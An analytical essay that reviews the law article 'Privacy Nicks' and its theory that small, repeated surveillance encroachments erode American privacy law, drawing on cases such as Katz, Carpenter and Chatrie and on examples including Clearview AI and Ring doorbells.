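# "Privacy Nicks": Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan on how law normalizes surveillance

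## What a privacy nick is

A privacy nick is a small loss of privacy that does little or no harm when it happens, such as when a doorbell camera films a neighbor walking past or a phone scans its owner's face to unlock. The name alludes to death by a thousand cuts. Its counterpart, the "privacy chop", is a single large loss of privacy that people notice immediately. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan introduced the term "privacy nick" in *Privacy Nicks* (2024), published in the *Washington University Law Review*, to explain why surveillance in the United States keeps spreading while privacy law, on paper, keeps getting stronger. Woodrow Hartzog is a law professor at Boston University, and Evan Selinger is a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Johanna Gunawan was a doctoral student in computer science at Northeastern University when they wrote the article.

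The usual view of privacy law is more hopeful. The law professor Orin Kerr holds that when a new tool gives the police much more power, courts tighten the rules on searches and so restore the old balance. Hartzog and colleagues think no such balance can return if the standard for judging surveillance shifts along with the people under surveillance. They do not number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

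1. Judges and legislators set the limits of surveillance largely by what people expect and accept.
2. They pass over encroachments too small to count as a violation.
3. People who meet small encroachments again and again come to expect less privacy.

So legal protection weakens whenever people expect less privacy, and no fixed rule stops it from weakening further. The law comes to allow "whatever people will tolerate", and Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan expect people to end up tolerating everything. The first premise relies heavily on the courts' "reasonable expectation of privacy" test, which ties protection to what a person expects and what society accepts as reasonable. The third premise is a claim about psychology and needs psychological evidence.

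Taken strictly, these premises support only the claim that the limit *can* keep falling. To show that it *will*, "Privacy Nicks" openly relies on a slippery slope argument, while granting that such arguments are often fallacious. Its forecast is only as good as the mechanism behind it, and one mechanism, borrowed from the law professor Eugene Volokh, is falling cost. Suppose a town buys street cameras under a strict policy, with the support of residents who would never have voted for facial recognition. Years later, the recognition software costs next to nothing to add. Because the cameras are already up, supporters can present the upgrade as a bargain, and opponents have a harder case to make than they had at the start. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan think Americans would probably have rejected the cameras and the software if both had arrived together, which is plausible but can't be tested.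 The mechanism explains why the next step gets easier, but it doesn't show that nobody will ever stop. The paper accepts this and argues that the outcome is avoidable if lawmakers act on the small steps.

### Obscurity and the cost of watching

The theory requires privacy to be a matter of degree. "Privacy Nicks" adopts law professor Neil Richards's definition of privacy as "the degree to which human information is neither known nor ...". Under this definition, people who show their faces on the street still lose some privacy when a machine attaches names to their faces, whereas if privacy meant secrecy, they would have none left to lose there. The paper calls any deployment that changes how far human information is known or used an encroachment, whether or not it hurts anyone.

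In his 2021 essay *What is Privacy?*, Hartzog had already called this definition "provisional", a way to get people talking about the same thing so that they can move on to writing rules. Following the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, he treats privacy as an umbrella term for many related things and finds any single definition too broad or too narrow. The definition is therefore deliberately vague, and the vagueness recurs when Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan have to draw the line between a nick and a chop.

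Much of the privacy people have in practice is obscurity, the protection they get when information about them is hard to find or understand. Someone can march in a crowd, gossip with a friend or live down a teenage mistake because looking into it would take more trouble than it is worth. The time, money and labor that surveillance takes are its transaction costs. Hartzog and colleagues compare these costs to a dial: the higher it is set, the fewer people bother to look. People adapt to the current setting without much thought, for instance by lowering their voices in public. But a lowered voice gives much less protection against software that identifies speakers by their voices.

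The idea that difficulty protects people much as law does comes from *Structural Rights in Privacy*, by the legal scholar Surden (2007). Surden observed that prices, social disapproval and "structure", meaning the physical and technical limits of the world, restrain behavior as law does, by making some conduct harder or less attractive. Surden then took up the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's definition of a right, in which one person's right consists in other people's duty to hold back. If something other than law makes others hold back just as reliably, and society relies on it in place of a law, the person has something that works like a right, which Surden called a structural right.

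Some structural constraints are designed, like a fence. Others are by-products of the technology available at the time, and these "latent" constraints are easy to miss. People expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private because onlookers cannot see through it from a distance, and no legislature has needed to forbid them to. Latent constraints are weak protection because an invention can remove them while the law stays the same. "Privacy Nicks" uses faces as an example. Until recently, no machine could reliably identify a stranger from a photograph, and people can remember only so many faces, so anyone on the street was fairly anonymous without a law to make them so.

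Hartzog and colleagues take the idea of structural rights further than Surden did. They write that legal gaps which permit facial recognition without consent "destroy our structural rights", as if the right were already established. Surden offered the idea as a thought experiment for policymakers, who should ask whether an interest that practical difficulty used to protect now deserves a law, and could decide that it doesn't. Surden also pointed out that practical obstacles block harmless or useful conduct along with the bad, so a law replacing one can be narrower. He worried most about sudden losses, when a new technology makes a protection collapse, while Hartzog and colleagues use the nick to try to describe gradual ones.

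Slow losses of obscurity are hard to describe because there is no agreed method for saying when people have lost too much. Hartzog and colleagues concede this and use the terms "nick" and "chop" instead.

### Nicks, chops and four questions

A privacy nick is a deployment of technology that makes information about people more known or used but carries "a reasonably low or negligible risk of immediate harm". A privacy chop makes that information so much more known or used that it creates "a significant, immediate, and unreasonable risk of privacy harm". "Privacy Nicks" classifies particular deployments of a technology, released to particular people for a particular purpose, so facial recognition as such is neither a nick nor a chop.

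Because of the word "immediate," a deployment that will do great damage in twenty years but none this year is a nick. That is intended, since "Privacy Nicks" is about slow damage. But a moderate immediate risk fits neither definition very well, and neither does a serious risk that someone could defend as reasonable.

To tell the two apart in practice, the authors offer four questions:

1. How far does the deployment cut the cost of surveillance?
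2. How far does it challenge privacy norms?
3. How much power does it give the watchers, in appearance and in fact?
4. How many people does it stand to affect?

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan write that a deployment may be a nick if the answer to "any four of these questions" is "not much", even if the answer to the others is "significantly". There are only four questions, so they almost certainly meant any *of these four*, though the same wording appears in both a March 2023 draft and the published version. This reading fits their statement elsewhere that nicks have "some but not all the elements of privacy chops". It also fits how they class a small Amazon drone that films the inside of a house. They call it a nick after considering only its reach, which was limited because Amazon sold it by invitation.

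On that reading, a single low answer makes something a nick, and a chop has to score high on every question. This makes the nick a very wide category and means the questions can conflict with the definitions. Hartzog and colleagues count it as a chop when someone uses PimEyes, a face-search website, to stalk another person. The danger is immediate and serious, but a stalker may have only one victim, which points to a nick under the fourth question. Hartzog and colleagues partly address this by adding that impact can mean severity as well as reach.

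### Clearview AI and the Ring doorbell

Clearview AI is their example of a chop. The company gathered photographs of faces from across the internet, built a facial recognition tool on them and offered it to police forces. It had about three billion images when the *New York Times* exposed it in January 2020.

Police officers could now go from a photograph of a stranger to a name with almost no effort. Hartzog and colleagues think this matching changed matters, and that the public might hardly have noticed the collection of images alone. People knew that their faces were online, but few imagined that someone had already put them all in one place, and no company or government agency was known to hold anything similar. Facebook and Twitter sent cease-and-desist letters, and other large technology companies followed. The police gained power over people who had counted on being unknown to them.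 Hartzog and colleagues estimate that three billion images could yield poor faceprints of three billion people or good ones of a smaller number. The upper figure assumes one photograph per person, which is surely wrong for pictures from social media. Their more cautious estimate is more convincing. If the system could identify only one percent of three billion people, that would still be thirty million.

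The damage was also hard to undo. In 2021, Canada's privacy commissioner called Clearview's activities illegal but could not make the American company delete Canadians' photographs. That November, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would delete its own face templates, but Clearview still had its copies of pictures from Facebook.

By October 2021 Clearview was claiming ten billion images. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan do not count this growth as a second chop, although it added some seven billion images, more than twice the original stock. They argue that a chop has to happen within a limited period, and the one they describe ends with the exposé of January 2020. They find the later growth alarming "in other ways". The obvious difference between the two periods is that people had heard of Clearview by the second.

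Ring, the doorbell camera company that Amazon bought in 2018, is the hard case. It resembles a chop on cost because it made security footage of ordinary streets quick and cheap to collect. It also resembles one on power. According to news reports cited in the paper, Ring had partnerships with 400 police forces in August 2019 and more than 2,000 police and fire departments by January 2021, and some Ring employees had improper access to customers' video. Its reach is also large. It sold nearly 400,000 devices in December 2019 alone and over 1.4 million in 2020, almost as many as its next four competitors combined.

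That leaves norms. Banks, government buildings and corner shops had used security cameras for years, and Ring took most of a decade to spread. Hartzog and colleagues suspect that a few decades ago people would have scoffed or gasped at the idea of a whole block of neighbors with cameras. They treat Ring as the best illustration of a nick because its growth was a "slow boil". They add that Ring could hardly have sold so well in 2020 if it had alarmed people. This is weak evidence, because the buyers do the watching and sales figures don't measure how passers-by feel.

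The category also includes two milder cases. When Apple introduced Face ID in 2017, it scored low on every question. The phone encrypted the faceprint and kept it on the device, so Apple built no database of names and faces. Windows and Android devices had offered something similar two years earlier, and only buyers of the iPhone X got Face ID. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan call it "barely a privacy encroachment at all", but they worry that when Apple later made it standard on iPhones, millions of people got into the habit of having a machine scan their faces every day. The second case is summer camps that use facial recognition to pick out children in the photographs they send home. Parents already expect camp staff to watch their children closely, so the immediate risk hardly rises. But parents who accept facial recognition at camp may find it harder to object to it at school.

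### Where the definition gives trouble

Face ID at its launch and Ring in 2020 have little in common except that neither shocked anyone. Ring scores like Clearview on three of the four questions, but it counts as a nick because people were already used to cameras. According to the theory, they were used to cameras because of earlier nicks. This is a problem for the definition, because whether something counts as a nick then depends on the process that the concept should help to explain.

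This can be read as a feedback loop over time rather than a vicious circle. Cameras in shops and banks changed what people expected, so doorbell cameras met little resistance, and the next device will meet less. Hartzog and colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which each chop sets a new baseline for privacy and nicks then lower it further. A feedback loop is a respectable explanation, but this one has two drawbacks.

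"Privacy Nicks" introduces the nick as a form of encroachment that people rarely resist. If weak resistance is part of what makes a deployment a nick, then weak resistance to nicks is not evidence for the theory. Testing the theory requires a measure of size that excludes public reaction. Supporting it would then require evidence that encroachments that are small by that measure make people less likely to resist later ones.

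The other problem is practical, and probably worse for the paper's aims. A lawmaker who went through the four questions once a decade would find fewer chops each time, because fewer things would surprise people. Clearview's extra seven billion images are a small example. Hartzog and colleagues fault the courts for letting the legal standard change with public expectations, but the answer to their own second question changes in the same way.

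Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan answer demands for precision by saying that their questions are "just shorthand heuristics", rough tools for lawmakers and judges rather than variables to measure. This works as a defense of a search method, because the stated purpose is to find practices that get too little scrutiny, and a practice that shocks nobody is a sensible place to look, whatever the reason. It also fits the view in Hartzog's earlier essay that people can put off drawing lines and work on particular problems, although a legislature that wants to ban something has to draw the line at some point. But a rough tool still cannot both pick out the nicks and prove that nicks go unnoticed, and its roughness does not stop the drift.

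The formal definitions in the paper offer a possible repair, though "Privacy Nicks" does not propose it. They depend on the risk of immediate harm and leave out norms, so the second question could serve as only a warning sign. One could then measure how much easier surveillance has become against the obscurity people had before the first camera went up, which is close to the baseline that interested Surden. The drawback is that Ring, with its police partnerships and prying employees, might count as a chop. Or the answer might depend on what counts as one deployment. Ten years of Ring taken as a single deployment is enormous, while each new model or software update is small, and the paper's definition allows either.

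"Privacy Nicks" raises another difficulty, that "one person's nick might be another person's chop". It draws on Chris Gilliard and David Golumbia, two critics of surveillance who use the phrase "luxury surveillance" for monitoring that people pay for and enjoy, such as a Fitbit that tracks its wearer's exercise. Similar technology can burden people who never chose it. Gilliard's example is Detroit, where cameras, microphones and facial recognition are supposedly there to help residents, though there is little evidence that they reduce crime. Customers who fill their own homes with such devices help make the surveillance that others didn't choose look normal. Data that some people disclose can also burden others. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen has shown how organizations draw conclusions about whole populations from small disclosures, then apply them to people who share a trait with those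 who disclosed, and sometimes to people who don't.

The appeal to rough heuristics works better here. A legislator can ask how much power a doorbell camera gives its owner, then consider the same question from the point of view of the people it films. But "Privacy Nicks" offers no rule for when the answers conflict. In discussing norms, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan write that it hardly matters whether experts or laypeople do the perceiving, because what counts is the change for society overall. Applied to risk, the same reasoning would classify a deployment as a "nick" whenever most people are safe from it, even though, by their own account, communities of color and other vulnerable groups are hit first and hardest.

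## Why privacy law passes over small intrusions

American courts and regulators rarely step in until a loss of privacy is serious. They act against breached confidences, lies about data practices, identity theft that costs people money, and police who skip the required procedure before a search. Below that level, they mostly follow the maxim that the law does not deal with trifles. Hartzog and colleagues blame three habits of judges and lawmakers: looking for concrete harm, treating exposure or consent as a waiver of privacy, and judging each act by its immediate effect on one person. These habits help explain why small encroachments go unchallenged, but they give less support to the stronger claim that the legal limit drops whenever people's expectations drop.

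### The demand for harm

Anyone who sues in federal court has to show an injury. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court required a "concrete harm" closely related to one that American courts have traditionally recognized, even where Congress has let people sue without proving harm. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let people claim damages for the false flag if TransUnion had sent it to another business, but not if it had stayed in the company's files. Under that rule, a passer-by filmed by a doorbell camera has little chance of showing an injury.

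Courts also won't hold anyone liable for negligence without a recognized injury, such as physical harm, financial loss or a damaged reputation. Before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can treat a practice as unfair, it has to find that the practice is likely to cause an injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

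Hartzog and colleagues grant that passing over small intrusions is reasonable from one point of view, since perhaps no single nick deserves a remedy. But they object that the law ignores the nicks' combined effect. They cite the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, who point out that an unwanted email or a broken promise about data sharing looks minor, but hundreds or thousands of companies do such things to millions of people. Because each claim fails separately, no court ever weighs the combined harm.

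The harm requirement is good support for the premise that the law passes over small encroachments, but it does little to support the premise that legal limits follow expectations. The requirement is strict, but it doesn't loosen when people get used to cameras, and *TransUnion* ties it to injuries that courts recognized in the past. It helps explain how small losses accumulate, but not why the legal limit would move.

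Legislators can also remove the bar, as Illinois did with its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. "Privacy Nicks" does not make this comparison. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case about a boy's thumbprint for an amusement park pass, the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue over a violation without showing any further injury. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), about employees who scanned their fingers at work, the same court counted every scan as a separate violation. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind by the same company, but left the *Rosenbach* rule in place. Ignoring small violations is therefore a choice, and the amendment suggests that legislators make it partly because penalties add up when a harmless act is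 repeated thousands of times.

### Waiver

An Illinois employer can still scan its workers' fingers every day if they have signed a consent form. Consent makes the encroachment permissible, and judges often treat merely being visible as a kind of consent.

The leading examples come from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. If a police method doesn't count as a "search", officers don't need a warrant to use it. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers followed a car using a radio beeper. The Supreme Court found no search, because a driver on public roads shows the route to "anyone who wanted to look". In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), the police went through garbage bags left at the curb. The Court reasoned that animals, children, scavengers and snoops could get at the bags, so the people who put them out had lost any claim to keep the police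 away.

Both rulings allow the police to seek out information because a stranger could conceivably find it. But strangers hardly ever follow a car for hours or sort through a neighbor's trash, because it takes too much effort. People rely on the obscurity this creates, but the waiver reasoning gives it no weight. Hartzog and colleagues find the same reasoning in lower courts. One New York judge compared posting a tweet to screaming it out of a window. Other judges have refused to punish people who took photographs up women's skirts, on the ground that the women were in public.

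The commercial version is "notice and choice", under which the FTC once treated consumers as having consented to a data practice if they had some kind of notice of it and some kind of choice about it. Nobody can read every app's privacy policy, so people click "I Agree" without reading. Hartzog and colleagues think consent is knowing and voluntary only when requests are infrequent, the possible harms are vivid, and people have a reason to take each request seriously. Nicks fail all three conditions almost by definition, because the requests never stop, the danger is remote, and no single click matters much. Few everyday data practices could meet such demanding conditions, which is a better reason to take some decisions away from consumers than to redesign the consent form.

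Waiver, unlike the harm requirement, depends on how exposed people already are. As more of life takes place in front of cameras and through apps, judges can find that people have waived more of their privacy, even if they simply have fewer private places left.

### One person and one act at a time

"Privacy Nicks" calls the remaining habit "proximity", which covers two kinds of narrow focus, one of them on oneself. Privacy notices encourage people to consider their own risks, and California's privacy act lets residents make a company delete information it collected from them, but not what it learned about them from somebody else. No consent form describes the harm to other people. Hartzog and colleagues point out that this harm can fall on minorities when a majority accepts a technology that suits it.

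The law also focuses on single acts. Judges ask whether one request for data, or one use of a device on a particular day, was a search. They less often consider how many such devices a police department has bought. Private lawsuits have the same gap. When thousands of people share a mildly embarrassing video, each does little harm, but the person in it bears the combined effect. In negligence cases, the injured person has to show that the harm would not have happened without this particular defendant, which is hard when thousands of others contributed.

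Some examples are weaker. Hartzog and colleagues criticize federal health privacy rules for requiring patients to complain within 180 days of learning about a violation. Most legal claims have a deadline, and this one has little to do with the size of the harm.

### How the Katz test can erode itself

*Katz v. United States* (1967) ties legal protection to expectations most directly. Investigators recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth. He had closed the door, and people at the time regarded a closed booth as a place for private talk. Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion introduced the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test, which requires that a person actually expect privacy and that society accept that expectation as reasonable.

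The requirement of an actual expectation of privacy is easy to undermine. In 1974 the law professor Anthony Amsterdam imagined a government that announced on television every half hour that everybody was under electronic surveillance. Nobody could then expect privacy, so on a literal reading nobody would have Fourth Amendment protection. Hartzog and colleagues think no such announcement is necessary today, because ordinary exposure to surveillance has the same effect less noticeably.

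Whether the reasonableness requirement erodes too depends on what "reasonable" means. "Privacy Nicks" discusses Winston Smith, the hero of George Orwell's *1984*, who keeps a diary although he knows that the authorities will probably read it, and quotes Robert McArthur, who argues that Smith's wish for privacy is still reasonable. Surveillance can wear the test away completely if judges ask what people do expect, but not at all if they ask what people are entitled to expect. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone location data, wrote that "nobody knows" which question the test requires. He would abandon the test and ask whether the police had searched someone's "papers" or "effects", the words of the Fourth Amendment.

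*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) combines a fixed standard with one that can change. Police had used a thermal imager on a house to look for signs of marijuana growing inside. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, called this a search and set out to preserve the degree of privacy against the government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. But he also relied on thermal imagers not being "in general public use", which suggests that the protection could lapse once enough people owned one. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the majority gave no hint of how much use was enough. He also called the criterion "somewhat perverse", since the threat to privacy will probably grow as intrusive equipment spreads. Of the rulings that Hartzog and colleagues discuss, this one fits their theory best, because people could unknowingly end a constitutional protection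 by buying enough of these devices.

Scalia later warned of a slippery slope himself, in his dissent from *Maryland v. King* (2013). The majority let the police take DNA from people arrested for serious offenses, and he predicted that the restriction to serious offenses would not last.

### Settled norms and waiting judges

Judges who apply these tests usually rely on their own sense of social norms rather than on surveys. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* (Tokson and Waldman, 2021) describes two ways this goes wrong. Under the "closure principle", judges treat a norm as permanently settled and build it into the law. Under the "nonintervention principle", they put off ruling on a new technology until its norms become clear. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), about a public employer that read its employees' text messages, the Supreme Court declined to say much about new technology before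 "its role in society has become clear".

Treating norms as settled is bad sociology, and Tokson and Waldman show that it can lock in discriminatory ones. But it can sometimes protect privacy, since a judge who regards phone calls as permanently private will keep protecting them after callers have stopped caring. Waiting for norms to settle does more to normalize surveillance. In the meantime, the police can use the technology, and the companies that design and market the products, and profit from the data, have years to shape the norm.

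Once judges do rule, they tend to compare the new tool with one they have already allowed and look only at the difference. In *United States v. White* (1971), the Supreme Court let undercover agents record a suspect's conversations because earlier cases had allowed agents without recorders. In 2008, a federal appeals court let agents monitor a person's email and internet traffic because an earlier case had allowed a similar device for dialed phone numbers. Tokson and Waldman call this extension of familiar equipment to new uses "surveillance creep". It may be the best evidence for the theory of nicks, and it requires no change in public opinion, since precedent alone can expand the surveillance that courts allow.

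Tokson and Waldman's work isn't evidence that the law follows what the public expects. They define norms as repeated practices that have gained social approval, and they explicitly set aside the attitudes a survey would measure. Their cases show that judges rely on what they take to be customary, which could be well above or below what most people expect.

Orin Kerr expects courts to restore balance when new tools change police power "in a significant way", a process he calls "equilibrium adjustment". It is supposed to prevent this kind of drift, but Hartzog and colleagues call it impossible under the current rules. Part of the difficulty is that a nick seldom looks significant when it happens. Kerr also advises the Supreme Court to leave a new technology alone until its use and social effects have stabilized, and by then people, including judges, may be used to it.

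The law professor Andrew Ferguson drew six "future-proofing" principles from recent Supreme Court cases to help judge technologies earlier. Courts should not equate digital surveillance with its older counterparts, and they should be suspicious of tools that aggregate data, store it permanently, track people, allow arbitrary policing or permeate daily life. The more of these principles a tool violates, the more likely a court is to find that using it counts as a search. Hartzog and colleagues call the list an excellent blueprint but object that it still depends on thresholds. A tool has to track enough, store enough or violate enough of the principles, and tools that fall below the threshold spread freely.

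The objection is fair, but their main example, the health-tracking apps of the COVID-19 pandemic, doesn't illustrate it. Governments released these apps on a huge scale with little legal resistance, and Canada was slow to shut them down. By the paper's own account, the apps would have violated most of Ferguson's principles and would normally have counted as chops. They met little resistance because there was an emergency, which is a different weakness from missing small steps.

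### When the Supreme Court did add things up

Some of the cases behind Ferguson's list are the best evidence against "Privacy Nicks". In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had attached a GPS tracker to a car. The majority relied on the physical trespass, but five justices agreed in separate opinions that such tracking was itself a search, even on public roads. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that following a suspect for an extended period used to be difficult and costly, so people had come to expect that the police would not do it. His reasoning is very close to Surden's structural right because it treats practical difficulty as the source of a legal right. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended the reasoning to phones and held that taking seven days of a person's cell tower records was a search. The justices left open whether the police could take less than that without a warrant,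 and a short look at someone's movements would be a very good example of a nick.

The U.S. Supreme Court closed that gap in June 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, the police got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to list the phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. An appeals panel had found that this was not a search, because the data covered only two hours and Chatrie had voluntarily exposed it to Google, but six justices disagreed.

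Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion rejects versions of all three habits. On size, she wrote that the Court had never understood Fourth Amendment protections to begin only when an intrusion "goes too far", and noted that the recordings in *Katz* lasted just 18 minutes. On waiver, the government argued that Chatrie had switched on Location History himself. It relied on the "third-party doctrine", a rule from two 1970s cases that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a bank or phone company. Kagan replied that Google kept prompting users to switch the service on, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and did not tell them how often or how precisely it would track them. On single acts, she considered the whole database, from which the police could pick any two hours, rather than only the two hours at issue.

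The majority also treated people's reliance on technology as a reason to protect their privacy. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that phones and apps have become so necessary that people give up no protection from the police by using them in ordinary ways. If judges protected privacy less as people got used to more surveillance, Location History should have lost its protection, because more than 500 million people had turned it on. The ruling shows that "impossible" is too strong a word for equilibrium adjustment, though "Privacy Nicks" came out two years earlier.

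The ruling was slow to come, however. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By the time the justices ruled, Google had moved the data onto users' own phones and could no longer answer such warrants. The justices also left it to the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was valid, and Chatrie may lose anyway because the officers relied on it in good faith. Alito pointed out in dissent that the ruling, on its face, covers only location data, so shopping records and search histories still fall under the third-party doctrine. The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, so *Chatrie* doesn't limit what Google does with the data or what a neighbor films with a doorbell camera.

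Automatic license plate readers, the roadside cameras that log passing cars, will test how far the reasoning goes. In *Carpenter*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had tracked a car only on public roads, while phones go into homes and doctors' offices. Plate readers also track cars only on public roads, but a network of them lets the police look back at the movements of drivers whom nobody suspected at the time, which also troubled the justices. Police can expand from a few cameras in one town, which resemble the beeper, to thousands of linked ones, which resemble the GPS tracker in *Jones*. If they add one camera at a time, no single purchase obviously turns the network into a search.

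### Whether expectations follow the courts

Ever since *Katz*, judges and scholars have worried that the test is circular, because people's expectations may depend on what the courts allow. Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), tested this with surveys around *Riley v. California* (2014), in which a unanimous Supreme Court required a warrant to search the phone of someone under arrest. Immediately after the ruling, people expected more privacy in their phones, but the effect was small and appeared only among the 40 percent who had heard of the case. A year later, expectations had returned to their earlier level, and they were still there after two years.

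This finding counts against one feedback loop that would worsen the slide, in which permissive rulings lower people's expectations and the lower expectations then justify more permissive rulings. If a clear and widely reported decision barely changes expectations, an obscure one about email monitoring probably won't either. The finding also counts against Tokson and Waldman's hope that courts can improve norms as early limits on smoking did. Smoking bans changed people's daily experience, though, and few people ever have the police search their phones.

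Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that expectations of privacy are far more stable than most judges and commentators assume. But they measured how people responded to a court ruling, *Riley*, while the theory of nicks concerns how people respond to technology. People who have never heard of the ruling can still get used to a camera on every porch. Survey answers stayed steady over two years, which is mild evidence against a rapid decline in expectations of privacy but can't rule out one that takes decades.

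## Does repeated exposure make people accept surveillance?

The theory of privacy nicks depends on the claim that people who live with cameras, apps and sensors come to expect less privacy. A legal standard based on people's expectations weakens only if those expectations fall.

### Why the slope needs a cause

Hartzog and colleagues call their slippery slope argument "empirical", meaning that events could prove it wrong. They accept that they must explain why nothing is likely to weaken the cause of the slide before the damage is done, because critics of such forecasts usually object that people notice trouble and change course in time.

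The most solid cause "Privacy Nicks" offers is Volokh's falling costs, which work through budgets. They could expand surveillance even in a town where everyone still disliked the cameras as much as on the day they went up, so they can explain its growth without anyone coming to accept it. The same is true of fear, another cause the paper discusses. People whose lives are exposed are easier to blackmail or discredit, so resisting the watchers gets riskier, and frightened people may keep quiet without changing their minds.

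Hartzog and colleagues describe a psychological "vicious inevitability cycle" of nicks and chops. Once people are used to nicks, companies take advantage of this to carry out a chop unchallenged, and the next chop meets even less resistance.

The cycle doesn't fit well with the paper's definitions. A chop is supposed to provoke people, as Clearview did. But the cycle requires a chop that succeeded because earlier nicks had weakened people's resistance, and "Privacy Nicks" doesn't give a clear example of one.

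Their example of a slope in its early stages is Just Walk Out, a system Amazon tried in some Whole Foods supermarkets. Cameras and sensors recorded what shoppers picked up, and Amazon billed them after they left. Shoppers could sign in with a palm scan or a QR code, or decline and pay at a kiosk with a card or cash. Amazon said it had no plans to use the video for advertising. Hartzog and colleagues see these safeguards as ways to avoid resistance, and conclude that Amazon had begun "inevitably desensitizing and acclimating an entire population".

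A pilot program that shoppers could refuse is weak evidence for that conclusion. The only evidence Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan cite about the shopping itself is one reporter's account of buying groceries. It can't show whether customers' views of surveillance changed, and those who scanned their palms may already have been comfortable with it.

### Ceasing to notice and coming to approve

Hartzog and colleagues draw on a 2021 essay by Selinger and Judy Rhee that distinguishes two psychological processes. In "unexceptional habituation", people stop noticing surveillance because it is everywhere, much as they have stopped marveling at a GPS that talks. In "favorably disposed normalization", routinely being watched inclines people to think that surveillance is acceptable, or even good.

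Ceasing to notice surveillance is very different from accepting it. Someone who no longer notices a camera may have no opinion of it, and could object as soon as somebody points it out. Others may be resigned: they notice the camera and dislike it, but put up with it because resistance seems futile. Hartzog and colleagues allow for this when they concede that people's apparent indifference might be a façade. Elsewhere they blur the difference, for instance when they write that "with acclimation comes resignation" and then treat both as a change in what people consider a fair tradeoff.

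Blurring resignation with approval weakens their legal argument less than their political one. Someone resigned to surveillance doesn't actually expect privacy, so resignation is enough to erode that part of the *Katz* test, even if nobody comes to like being watched. Voters are harder to predict, because a public that has come to approve of surveillance will probably leave it alone, but a resigned public may turn against it as soon as people think they can win.

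### What the psychologists studied

Most of the research behind the second process is not about surveillance. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed, in experiments with things such as nonsense words and photographs of strangers, that people come to like things more just from encountering them repeatedly. Later experiments found that people are more likely to believe a false claim if they have heard it before. Nonsense words are harmless, though, and people may not come to like a device in the same way if they have some reason to dislike it.

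Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe found that people decide what is normal by combining how common something is with how good they think it is, so a practice can come to seem more normal by spreading. Hartzog and colleagues add that people feel better about things they consider normal. Someone who thinks using Facebook is wrong but normal may feel less bad about it, and have less reason to quit, than someone who thinks it is wrong and strange.

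This is plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. If people judge what is normal partly by what they think is good, then continued disapproval should limit how normal surveillance seems to them, however many cameras go up. The Facebook user in the example still thinks that using it is wrong, which is much closer to resignation than to approval.

People who act against their beliefs feel uncomfortable, and one way to feel better is to change the belief. The management professors Nathanael Fast and Arthur Jago applied this idea to people who stay on Facebook despite their reservations. Such people have few good alternatives and often hear that privacy is dead, so they can tell themselves that they might as well enjoy the benefits of being tracked. Of the proposed explanations, this kind of rationalization is the most useful to the theory because it describes how resignation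 might turn into approval. Researchers still need to follow the same people over time to see whether it does.

Some of the research they cite does concern surveillance. Clare Southerton and Emmeline Taylor studied young people on social media and concluded that the habit of constantly posting and refreshing makes them less aware of how closely the platforms watch them. This supports the first process, ceasing to notice. In a footnote, Hartzog and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that people who are familiar with a technology accept it more, including some on biometrics and facial recognition. These studies are relevant, but people who like a technology are also more likely to use it and so become familiar with it.

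### The case for not waiting

Hartzog and colleagues write that it remains an open question whether the second process exists, how common it is, and whether it carries over from one setting to another. They don't want lawmakers to wait for the ideal studies, which would follow people for a long time, because normalization may have gone too far by the time the results arrive.

This is a reasonable argument for precautions that impose little burden or are easy to reverse. It is weaker for burdensome ones, because it assumes that normalization is hard to undo, which nobody has shown either. If people who have stopped noticing cameras can start noticing them again, a few years' delay does less damage. The falling cost of surveillance is a better reason to act early. It is harder for a town to remove a camera network it has already paid for than to decide against buying one, even if all the psychology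 is wrong.

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan also argue that the psychological explanations are enough to show that the law leaves people's autonomy at risk, since people may be forming their views of surveillance without good reason. But these explanations describe how this could happen and aren't evidence that it does. Similar predictions by others add little support. Sundquist (2023), in *Surveillance Normalization*, warned that monitoring during the COVID-19 pandemic could get Americans used to government surveillance in general, and even dispose them to favor it, with the worst effects on racial minorities whom the police already watch more closely. He too argues from psychological findings, so his article doesn't test their prediction.

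Hartzog and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary school. It begins with fitness trackers in gym class, moves on to monitoring pupils' attention through their brain activity, and ends by feeding full brain scans into software that personalizes their lessons. They point out that the company BrainCo already sells a headband for the middle step, and that schools in the United States and China have tested it. But the headline of a Quartz report they cite calls the headband "too much even for Chinese parents", so the supposedly easy step from trackers to headbands had already met resistance.

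### Living under observation

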